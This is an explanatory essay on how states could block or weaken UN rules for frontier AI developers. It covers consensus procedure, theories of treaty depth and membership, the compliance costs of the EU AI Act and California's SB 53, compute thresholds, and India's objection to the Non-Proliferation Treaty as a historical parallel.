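# Who bears the costs of frontier AI rules, and which states would veto them

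## How one state can block a rule, and why it might

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these developers by a computing threshold, a minimum amount of calculation used to train a model. There are only a handful, and the leading ones work mainly in the United States and China, so these are the chief frontier host states. Some rules would bind only frontier developers, such as a duty to test a model before release or to report serious accidents. If governments took such a rule to the United Nations, about 190 states would have a say in it, and most of them have no frontier developer to regulate.

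The rule would cost those states almost nothing, and it might protect them from accidents or misuse that cross borders. They might still oppose it, because a state can lose things other than money. In some UN bodies, any one participant can block a decision.

### What a lone objector can do

Consensus means adoption without formal objection, which doesn't require full agreement. According to a secretariat note from the UN's commission on trade law (UNCITRAL 2007), a delegation can record its reservations about parts of a text and still let it through, but a formal objection from any one delegation prevents consensus. "Veto" has a narrow legal meaning in the Security Council, but here it means any act by which one state stops adoption, whether by formal right or by refusing consensus.

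The effect of an objection depends on the body. Most UN organs decide by consensus out of habit, but they must hold a vote if even one state asks. An objection there amounts to a request for a vote, which the objector may lose. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) describes an example from September 2024, when the General Assembly took up the Pact for the Future, a broad political declaration. Russia proposed an amendment and said it would distance itself from the pact if the amendment was not adopted. The Republic of the Congo, for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the pact without a vote.

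A few bodies cannot fall back on a vote when consensus fails. Rule 18 of the rules of procedure for the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in Geneva for negotiating arms treaties, requires it to take all its decisions by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision. UNCITRAL's note records the worry that where consensus is the only method, any one participant can "hold the others to ransom". Mexico complained in 2024 that the conference's veto paralyses it in the interests of a few states.

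Under the United Nations Charter, each member of the General Assembly has one vote and none has a veto. Recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of those present and voting, and most other questions need a simple majority. But on a matter like AI rules the Assembly can only recommend, so a majority there could not bind the United States or China to a rule on AI developers. The Security Council can bind every UN member. Its decisions need nine of fifteen votes, and on anything beyond procedure those nine must include the concurring votes of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), so either the United States or China could block a rule there.

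A state's power to block a rule depends on custom as well as formal rules. In the General Assembly's eightieth session, the First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted. The Second Committee (economic) and the Sixth (legal) mostly proceed by consensus, according to Ebo and Prizeman. A sponsor's choice of committee for an AI rule therefore affects how much a lone objection will count. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the universality that makes the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance legitimate also makes agreement harder.

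A state can get its way without blocking a rule outright if it secures dilution, the weakening of a rule's scope, force or verification to win or keep agreement. This happened in November 2026, when states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts especially harmful or indiscriminate arms, met to decide whether to open talks on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the meeting agreed instead on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" with no settled legal status. The 128 countries will continue talks until 2028 (Stanciuc, *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, 2026).

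Instead of vetoing a text, a state can let it pass and reject the parts it dislikes, which gives it less reason to block the whole. In July 2025, the United States let a UN working group adopt its final report on digital security, then dissociated itself from four paragraphs over references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals.

### Four reasons to object

The most obvious reason for a state to block a rule is present compliance cost, which is what a regulated party or its supervising state spends to meet the rule. For a rule on frontier developers, this cost falls almost entirely on those companies and their host states. Other countries would bear at most an indirect burden, such as higher prices, a delayed product or a membership fee.

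A state may also fear that a rule will limit what it can do later. A near-capable state could plausibly acquire the restricted technology and wants to keep that option. A cap that does not constrain it today might stop it from training a competitive model in ten years. An objection on these grounds is a development-rights objection. A related but broader motive is the wish not to depend on other people's technology and rules. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke, who formerly represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, sees that wish behind many countries' preference for making AI rules there.

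A state can also object to unequal status, even if it has no plan to build a frontier model. The Charter founds the UN on the "sovereign equality" of its members, and a rule that gives them unequal rights invites the objection that it is discriminatory. The Non-Proliferation Treaty invited this objection by letting five states keep nuclear weapons and forbidding them to every other party.

Finally, a state that already has a capability may refuse to let outsiders limit or inspect it. Money and equal treatment do not help much, because the state objects to the constraint itself.

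Diplomats seldom openly admit this last reason, that their government wants a free hand. Arguments about development and equality win sympathy at the UN, and such a government can use them instead, so the reason a state gives is weak evidence of its motive. Better evidence is whether the objection ended when somebody paid, when the rule gave states equal status, or never, and this test applies to the nuclear, seabed, ozone and AI cases. If payment ended the objection, the state probably cared about cost or lost opportunity. If equal treatment ended it, status mattered. If it survived serious offers of both, that suggests the state refused to be constrained.

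The test can mislead. Money may settle an objection that was about pride, and an offer often combines cash with a seat on a governing council. A state may also drop its objection because it is tired or isolated. If nobody ever made an offer, we learn very little from the state's continued objection.

### Does a wider membership mean a weaker rule?

The classic pessimistic answer comes from the political scientist Arild Underdal's 1980 book on managing the North-East Atlantic fisheries. His "law of the least ambitious programme" holds that when a measure needs agreement among all significant parties, and states judge it only on its own merits, collective action will stop at "measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" (quoted in Hovi and Sprinz, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*). Underdal allowed that arguments, side payments (money, technology or access in return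 for agreement) and political pressure can sometimes move a reluctant state.

In 1998 Underdal added to his law that only "pivotal" parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a veto in practice. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, entered into force even though the United States had rejected it. For frontier AI the pivotal parties are the host states, since a rule without them would miss most of the developers. A country with no developers could block the rule in a consensus body, but it could not stop the host states from making the same agreement elsewhere. The law also assumes that each state cares only about its own payoff and not about what others receive, which leaves no room for resentment of unequal status. It can therefore explain why a host state delays, but it is less useful for explaining why a state would object on grounds of dignity to a rule that does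 not reduce its payoff.

Hovi and Sprinz add that a veto can also keep a rule in place. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the sanctions were in force, any permanent member could veto lifting them. A state that expects a rule to be hard to undo has more reason to oppose it at the start.

Scholars had noticed that states mostly obey their treaties, even without much enforcement. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suspected that this was because most treaties require little. They defined the depth of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They pointed out that an orchestra that cuts its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before if it has switched to easier pieces.

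In their model of a tariff treaty, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts them by 5 per cent will hold if a state that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. As a real example, they cite the Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution, which reached consensus by dropping any meaningful limit on dumping, after which pollution rose. They suggest that this might be why regimes with many members tend to be shallow, but say they do not know whether the trade-off between membership and depth is real.

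Measured this way, the depth of a frontier AI rule varies by state. A testing duty requires no change from a country without developers, but it may require a large one from a host state. The reasoning of Downs and colleagues therefore predicts trouble from the few states that would have to change course, but it does not predict much about the many that would not.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the trade-off between broad membership and strict rules rests on an assumption that often fails, that every member must accept the same level of obligation. Suppose eleven states vote on one common pollution limit. If all of them join, the sixth-keenest state, the median, decides the limit. If only the five keenest join, the third-keenest decides it and the limit is tighter, so including reluctant members weakens the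 rule. But if each state can have its own limit, two committed states and one reluctant one gain nothing by loosening the limits on the committed pair, because the reluctant state wants a loose limit for itself and would rather the other two kept theirs tight.

In Gilligan's worked example, wider membership makes a treaty deeper. Without a treaty, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces the total to about 2.2. A treaty that excludes the fifth state, the heaviest polluter, reduces it only to about 3.5, and the other four together cut less than they would in the full treaty.

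This is encouraging for AI, where a rule can easily place heavy duties on host states and almost none on others. The model has limits, some of which Gilligan states. It counts only the states relevant to the problem, and it assumes that if any invited state refuses, everyone goes back to bargaining, so no state can gain by staying out. Another limit seems to me more serious here. In the five-state treaty, the heaviest polluter is allowed to emit about twelve times as much as three of its partners, and those partners mind only the pollution, whereas real governments would also mind the inequality. Giving states different obligations removes one source of dilution, but depending on the rule, it can also lead some states to object that they are being discriminated against. Other states would have little reason to resent a reporting duty on today's leading developers, but they would have good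 reason to resent a cap that lets those developers keep what they have and stops anyone else from catching up.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that the idea of a trade-off between depth and participation is too simple and probably misleading, because depth has several dimensions and a treaty can be demanding on one and lax on another.

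### A blocking condition

None of these theories covers cost, lost development and status together. The following condition does. It is this reference's own device, not a result from the literature. A state blocks a rule when

c + f + d − b − s > k

Here c is the present cost to the state, f the future development it expects to lose, d its loss of status, b the safety benefit it expects from the rule, s any side payment, and k what it loses by blocking, such as goodwill or favours in other negotiations. A refusal to be constrained enters as a value of c or f so high that no payment on offer could cover it.

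The numbers below are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| State | c | f | d | b | s | k | c + f + d − b − s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No developers | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Blocks |
| No developers, with side payment | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Accepts |
| No developers, equal status | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Accepts |
| Host state | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 | Blocks |

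The state without developers has no compliance costs but still blocks the rule. It gains 5 in safety but loses 4 in development and 3 in status, so it blocks because of the two losses together and would accept the rule if it faced only one of them. A side payment of 2 or equal status would change its decision. The test described earlier could therefore mislead an observer, who might see the state give way after a payment and wrongly conclude that it had never cared about status.

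The host state blocks the rule because of the compliance cost. Without that cost, its total would be −4 and it would welcome the rule. A payment of 2 would lower its total to 4, still well above the cost of blocking, and it is hard to see who would pay a rich host state much more. Negotiators are more likely to weaken the rule, though a weaker rule also protects less. If they halved the compliance cost to 5 and the benefit fell from 6 to 4, the total would be 3 and the host state would still block.

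The cost of blocking, k, can also change. In the 1980s the United Kingdom was the least willing member of the European Community in talks on a directive to limit pollution from large combustion plants, which needed unanimous approval. Hovi and Sprinz describe how other members compensated Britain's former allies until it stood alone and gave way. The payments went to other states, so their effect on Britain was to raise k. In the example above, raising k from 1 to 2 would be enough to get the state without developers to accept the rule.

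The condition also assumes that a state cannot escape the rule by staying out of it. A state that can escape this way has no need to block the rule. For example, a duty to report accidents would bind only the countries that joined. But if the countries that make advanced chips agreed to ban their sale, the ban would affect buyers that had never signed the agreement. Such a buyer has a strong reason to oppose the rule while it can still take part in the negotiations.

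## Who pays under the European Union and California rules

Two laws now bind frontier developers, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. They are the best evidence so far on c, the term in the blocking condition for a rule's present cost to a state. No foreign government could veto either law, so they reveal little about bargaining, but they show who must do the compliance work and roughly what it costs.

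### What the laws require

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51(2), quoted in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the law presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, can also designate a model below the threshold.

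Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A provider of a systemic-risk model must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

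The Act describes these extra duties in broad terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail for companies that sign it. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a company has two days under the Code to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code also calls for outside evaluators, though a company can do without them if its model closely resembles a safe one or if it cannot find qualified experts.

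The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the duties themselves. It can demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce risks, or have a model withdrawn from the market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

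SB 53 starts at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model on that scale, and it places extra duties on developers with annual gross revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. They need not hire an outside evaluator. The law also protects whistleblowers and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million, several hundred times the Californian cap.

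California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following later (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws. Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress could still suspend them. In June 2026 two members of the House published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

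### Which countries host the developers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, keeps the most detailed public list of large models. By June 2025 it had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, made by twelve developers based in four countries.

| Country | Developers | Models above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 26 |
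| China | ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu | 4 |
| France | Mistral | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1 |

The United Kingdom is a fifth host state if Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, counts as British. So four or five of the UN's 193 member states hosted a developer above the EU threshold. The United States may be the only host state above California's threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models over 10^26 operations, which were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

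These figures are rough. Few developers publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often infers it from a model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Aramco's model, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25, could easily be below the threshold, which would remove Saudi Arabia from the table. Another 22 models might belong above it. The EU law may also not cover some of the models, because it does not apply to those offered only outside the EU.

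The newer count is harder to trust than the older one. CSIS gives about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in May 2026. Adding the three models above 10^26 makes about eighteen above 10^25, well short of the 33 identified a year earlier. The computation used to train a finished model cannot decrease, so the two counts must use different criteria. The three largest models all date from 2025, and the newer count probably misses later models whose developers disclose too little. There is better evidence that frontier training is concentrated in two countries. An August 2026 chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database, shows the United States and China with nearly all estimated frontier training compute.

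Chinese developers may also bear less of the EU burden in practice than the table suggests. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports finding 39 of the training summaries that every provider of general-purpose AI models must publish, and judges that about 20 are missing. The lab found only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and others had recently released models. The companies publishing these summaries are mostly American and European.

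### What compliance costs a developer

Few estimates have been published, and most come from groups with a stake in the answer. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. The Future Society is a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to find low costs. But it based its estimate on the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version under negotiation, and used assumptions it called very conservative.

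A sceptic of AI legislation, writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), reached a similar result by a weaker method. He used leading language models to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about one full-time employee, but the models had no company accounts to work from.

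The same author had earlier tried this on a proposed federal reporting rule, which officials estimated would take 333 hours. AEI reports that Claude estimated 1,140 hours, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. He concluded that official figures tend to be too low. For the first year, that conclusion depends on Claude's estimate, since Grok's was only 14 per cent above the official figure and ChatGPT's was below it.

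Even the highest of these numbers is small next to training budgets. According to a statement in a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, covered companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train their most advanced models. If a company spent $200 million on a model and paid a generous $500 for each of the 2,810 hours, the paperwork would cost about $1.4 million, or 0.7 per cent of the training budget. The Future Society's upper figure of 1.34 per cent would come to about $2.7 million.

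Some estimates are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that the AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both estimates are for AI systems, such as a product built for a particular use, and the 17 per cent estimate dates from 2021, before the EU added its rules on general-purpose models. A cost of €400,000 might make a small product unprofitable, but it would be about 0.2 per cent of the cost of a $200 million training run.

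A more serious weakness of the low estimates is that they mainly cover documents and staff time. A rule costs more if it forces a company to run tests it would have skipped or to hold back a model while a competitor releases one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the EU Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. But CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that companies' published safety frameworks already match the Code closely. Both can be right, because a company may publish a policy and do little of what it describes. In the 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS also cites, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. For the other four, complying with the Code could cost much more than employing one person.

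The laws that survived are also the cheap ones. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after heavy industry opposition. Legislators then removed mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though Illinois kept it. The estimates therefore describe rules that had already been weakened at home. A treaty that required licences or independent testing would cost developers more, and a figure of around 1 per cent would be a poor guide to how their host states would respond.

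### What supervision costs a state

The EU needs specialists to supervise frontier developers, but the AI Office's projected staff and budget look inadequate, according to a report by the think tank Pour Demain described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The report recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030, equivalent to about six for each of the 27 member states.

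Most EU members host no covered developer, and they don't need their own inspectors for frontier models because the AI Office inspects them centrally. They do need national authorities for other parts of the Act, such as the rules on chatbots and deepfakes, and the European Commission says enforcement depends on members giving those authorities enough resources. That cost comes from regulating ordinary AI products, so a rule that applied only to frontier developers would not create it.

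A state with no developers would probably pay even less under a UN rule that made each government responsible for the companies it hosts. It might need one official to receive incident reports. If states set up a shared inspectorate, it would cost them $32 million a year, assuming 160 staff at $200,000 each. The smallest contributors to the UN's regular budget each pay 0.001 per cent of it, and at that rate they would pay $320 a year for the inspectorate.

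Such a state would then depend on inspectors in Washington and Beijing, or on an international office where it had little say. To check a frontier model for itself, it would need many of the same specialists as the EU, and few small countries could hire them. The rule costs these states little because they take no part in running it, but having no role could cause resentment. CSIS notes that voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent when governments, companies and academics worked out the common core of today's frontier laws.

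### Costs that reach other countries

Rules can also indirectly harm a country with no developers if a company decides not to sell there. This has happened at least once in the EU, when Meta declined to release an advanced model and cited regulatory uncertainty, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026). Users across the whole EU were left without it, although France was the only member with a developer in the table above.

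It is hard to say how much of this loss frontier rules caused. The explanation comes from Meta, which had an interest in blaming regulation. European law on personal data also adds to the uncertainty for anyone who trains models on what people post online.

Companies can avoid the EU's rule by not placing their models on the European market, an option that a global rule might not give them. A small country that adopted the same rule alone would run a greater risk of companies staying away, since a developer would lose little by leaving. But if host governments applied a testing duty to all their companies' models, wherever they were sold, a company could not avoid the duty by skipping one country. Every market might get the model a few weeks later, and no country would have more reason to object than the others.

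Host governments can also withhold models directly. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The directive was a security measure unrelated to the cost of complying with safety rules, but it gives other states a documented reason to fear that an arrangement run by host states could cut them off.

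A reduction in open-weight models would matter more to many countries than a delayed release. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its numerical parameters, or weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt it without the developer's permission. This is the easiest way for a government that cannot train a frontier model to get a system of its own. A rule that requires companies to shut down or withdraw models could discourage such releases, because a company cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The shutdown duty in SB 1047 would have created this problem. Later state bills dropped the duty, but the EU's power to order a model's withdrawal creates a milder version of the problem.

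So far this cost is conjecture, and there is some evidence against it. The AI Accountability Lab cites press reports from 2026 that open-weight Chinese models, released after the EU duties had begun to apply, were about as good as American ones. But most Chinese providers had not published the required summaries, so their releases may show only that they were ignoring the rule.

Higher prices are conjecture too, and the estimates above suggest any increase would be small. If compliance added 1.34 per cent to the cost of developing a model and the company passed all of it on, customers would pay at most about 1.3 per cent more. The actual increase would be smaller, since much of the price of an AI service covers running the model after training. The fee for an international inspectorate is also hypothetical, because no such body exists.

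### Why a fixed threshold catches more states

Almost all of these costs are small for a state without developers, but such a state may gain developers later. A threshold set as a fixed number of operations gets cheaper to reach each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses an estimate that chips become 1.65 times as efficient every year. If chip prices stayed the same, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $13 million after four years (100 divided by 1.65 four times). Only a few companies can spend $100 million on one model, but a national laboratory or a mid-sized company could spend $13 million. The law would then apply to developers in more countries without any change to its text.

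Kumar and Manning forecast how many models these thresholds would cover. They projected that the total compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, allocated a share of it to training, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the pattern of 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. When they wrote in April 2025, there were about 30 models above the lower threshold and two above the higher.

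Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with the 2030 figure ranging from 61 if investment stalled to 528 if it boomed. It projected 10 for the start of 2026, but CSIS reports a count of three for May. Either growth was slower than expected or, more likely, the public count is out of date.

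These forecasts count models, and the number of host states will grow more slowly because one company can release several models. The most likely new host states already have developers training at a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the United States has over half of the known models above 10^23 operations, where the EU's basic duties begin, and China has a quarter, while the EU has 45 and the United Kingdom 41. A developer at 10^23 that expanded its training runs as fast as the industry leaders, about 4.6 times a year, would pass 10^25 in about three years, but most will not keep up that pace. Kumar and Manning mention that the EU's duties could also extend to companies that modify someone else's model, which might bring in firms from countries where nobody trains a large model from scratch.

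France and Germany have already objected on these grounds, pushing the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. France had Mistral to protect. Germany had no developer in the table, so its position looks more like concern for firms that might pass the threshold later. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, though observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

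One alternative is a threshold that moves with the industry. Kumar and Manning considered a rule for models whose training runs are at least a tenth the size of the largest to date. It would cover a median of only 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, and it would not apply to a latecomer until it came close to the leaders. But a model's danger may depend on what it can do rather than on how it ranks, and under a moving threshold, a model as capable as those the law covers today would eventually fall outside the law.

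Someone must also have the power to adjust a fixed threshold. The European Commission can do so itself. In California, the Department of Technology makes a recommendation each year and the legislature decides, while New York lets its regulators write rules directly. A treaty that needed consensus for amendments would be much harder to change, since a single veto could keep the old threshold in place, just as one could keep the sanctions on Iraq in place.

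A fixed threshold therefore gives a near-capable state a reason to object before the rule costs it anything. In the ozone talks, developing countries raised a similar worry about their future growth. Negotiators could reduce this worry (f in the blocking condition) by writing a rising threshold into the treaty at the start. That would also reduce the safety benefit (b), because the models left unregulated would be more capable each year.

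## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the limits states later refused

France and Germany worried about a threshold that their companies might cross within a few years. The threshold in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a past date, so no country can now cross it. The treaty places little burden on most of its members. Even so, Indian diplomats called it discriminatory in 1967 and 1968, and governments have used similar arguments against stricter nuclear rules ever since.

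### The terms of the bargain

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the UN disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China, which first tested a bomb in 1964. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it builds later. India exploded its first device in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. A computing threshold for AI is less rigid than a fixed date, because any company that trains a large enough model takes on the same duties as the leading companies.

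Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states acquire them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to make or receive them. Article III requires these members, but not the five, to accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The ban on making or receiving weapons and the inspections therefore fall on the states without the weapon, whereas a testing duty on frontier AI developers would fall on the states that already have the technology.

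In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". Members also agree to share equipment, materials and information, with attention to the needs of developing areas. Article V promises cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for mining and digging canals. In Article VI, all members promise to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament and an end to the arms race. Inspectors can find undeclared plutonium, but Article VI sets no deadline and provides for no inspections, so it is hard to prove that a government has broken it.

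The treaty also affects countries that never joined. Article III forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment made for processing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. A country that refused to sign would still face this condition whenever it tried to buy reactor fuel from a member.

No single objector could have stopped the treaty in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the draft and took it to the General Assembly, which commended it by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the IAEA's roll-call record. It then needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and forty other states. Amending the treaty is much harder, because a majority of members must approve, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board. Any one of these can therefore block a change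 to the 1967 date.

### India's objection in public

In September 1967, V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate to the Geneva committee negotiating the treaty, said the draft imposed a "discriminatory prohibition" on states without nuclear weapons and gave the nuclear powers "a licence" to go on producing them (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting*, 1967). He wanted the treaty to balance the duties of the two groups, a principle the General Assembly had set for it in 1965.

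Trivedi proposed that if the article on safeguards singled out non-nuclear-weapon states, the committee should delete the reference to them. All states would then accept the same controls, and the nuclear powers could decide how strict to make them based on what they would accept themselves. He thought it unjustified to suspect only the weak and unarmed.

Trivedi also objected on grounds of development rights. He said India favoured spreading peaceful nuclear technology as much as it opposed spreading weapons, and that it wanted "no fetters of any kind" on peaceful development. The draft banned all nuclear explosives, including any meant for engineering, and Trivedi argued that this would leave the nuclear powers with a commercial monopoly. India's government had told Parliament much the same in March, adding that developing countries had a great need for nuclear science (Parliament of India,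 1967).

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament recorded that, at another meeting that year, Trivedi said "Nobody wants any compensation" about the demand that the nuclear powers stop producing material for weapons. He meant that halting production was part of what non-proliferation required, not something India wanted in exchange for signing. If he was sincere, no side payment would have changed India's position.

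### India's objection in private

In a secret note from April 1968, however, India's ambassador in the negotiations, M.A. Husain, lists four public grounds for calling the treaty discriminatory and then assesses most of them frankly (Husain 1968, *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'*).

The first ground was that the treaty did nothing to stop the nuclear powers from enlarging their own arsenals. Husain found this argument not very convincing, since most states saw the treaty as concerning the spread of weapons to new countries, and he called India's posture on it "purely tactical". He thought the second ground, the treaty's weak link with disarmament, was fair. On the third, that the treaty would hamper peaceful uses of nuclear energy, he noted that most countries were satisfied with Articles IV and V. India's basic complaint was about peaceful nuclear explosions,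 and he thought the distinction between these and weapons was scientifically untenable. He advised mentioning the fourth, unequal inspection, only lightly, because the American and British offer to open civil plants to inspectors was largely illusory and pressing the point would embarrass the Soviet Union.

Husain also wanted the delegation to avoid making too much of the Chinese bomb. If China looked like India's main reason for refusing to sign, the nuclear powers might remove that reason by offering stronger security guarantees. The committee of senior officials that reviewed his note took a similar approach. According to Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*, it told the delegation to vote for improvements on disarmament and then say that they did not go far enough, before anyone knew what the improvements would be.

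Kumar, writing for an Indian defence institute, concludes that India posed as idealistic to disguise its national interest, which included keeping open the option of building a bomb. Kumar's account of the strategy is persuasive, because India had decided to refuse before it knew what it might be offered. By the test set out at the start, the timing of that decision suggests that India was refusing to be constrained.

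There is still evidence that India minded the inequality. P. N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, drafted the final instructions, *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968). In them he recalled that India had refused to sign the peace treaty with Japan because it was "unequal and discriminatory". He added that India had "as much right to possess nuclear weapons as anybody else", though he considered possessing them neither necessary nor desirable. The instructions were top secret, so he was not trying to impress foreigners, although he may have been giving the delegates lines to use.

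China probably mattered more to India's refusal than its posturing or its grievance. The treaty's main benefit to most countries is that their neighbours promise not to build a bomb. China, India's most threatening neighbour, already had one, and the treaty would have let China keep it while India gave up the option. In terms of the blocking condition, India expected little safety (b) and a large loss of future capability (f), so it would probably have refused even if the loss of status (d) had been small.

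India did not try to obstruct the treaty, however. Husain advised against leading opposition to it, so as not to offend Washington and Moscow, and against criticising France, which might later supply nuclear help. India could refuse by staying out, and it abstained in the General Assembly, where its delegate called the promise on disarmament an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it". Staying out eventually hurt India. Weiss, in *India and the NPT*, describes decades of nuclear trade cut-offs that slowed its power programme. In 2008 the main supplier countries exempted India from their ban, without requiring it to sign the treaty or give up its weapons.

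### The case for an unequal treaty

Many governments agreed that the treaty was unequal and wanted it anyway. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1576th Meeting* records Sudan's delegate saying in May 1968 that he would have preferred limits on the nuclear powers' own arsenals and a promise not to use them against countries without such weapons. He nevertheless supported the draft: "Defective though it may be, there is greater danger in its rejection". He said that seven more countries could already build a bomb fairly quickly and that 36 had power or research reactors. If one of them went ahead, he argued, others would feel pressed to follow, and delay might leave the world with no treaty at all.

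A non-nuclear state can support the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it is safer if its neighbours are non-nuclear too, even if the five nuclear powers don't deserve their privilege. Sudan even defended the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, since a country could develop the technology openly, withdraw from the treaty, and soon have weapons.

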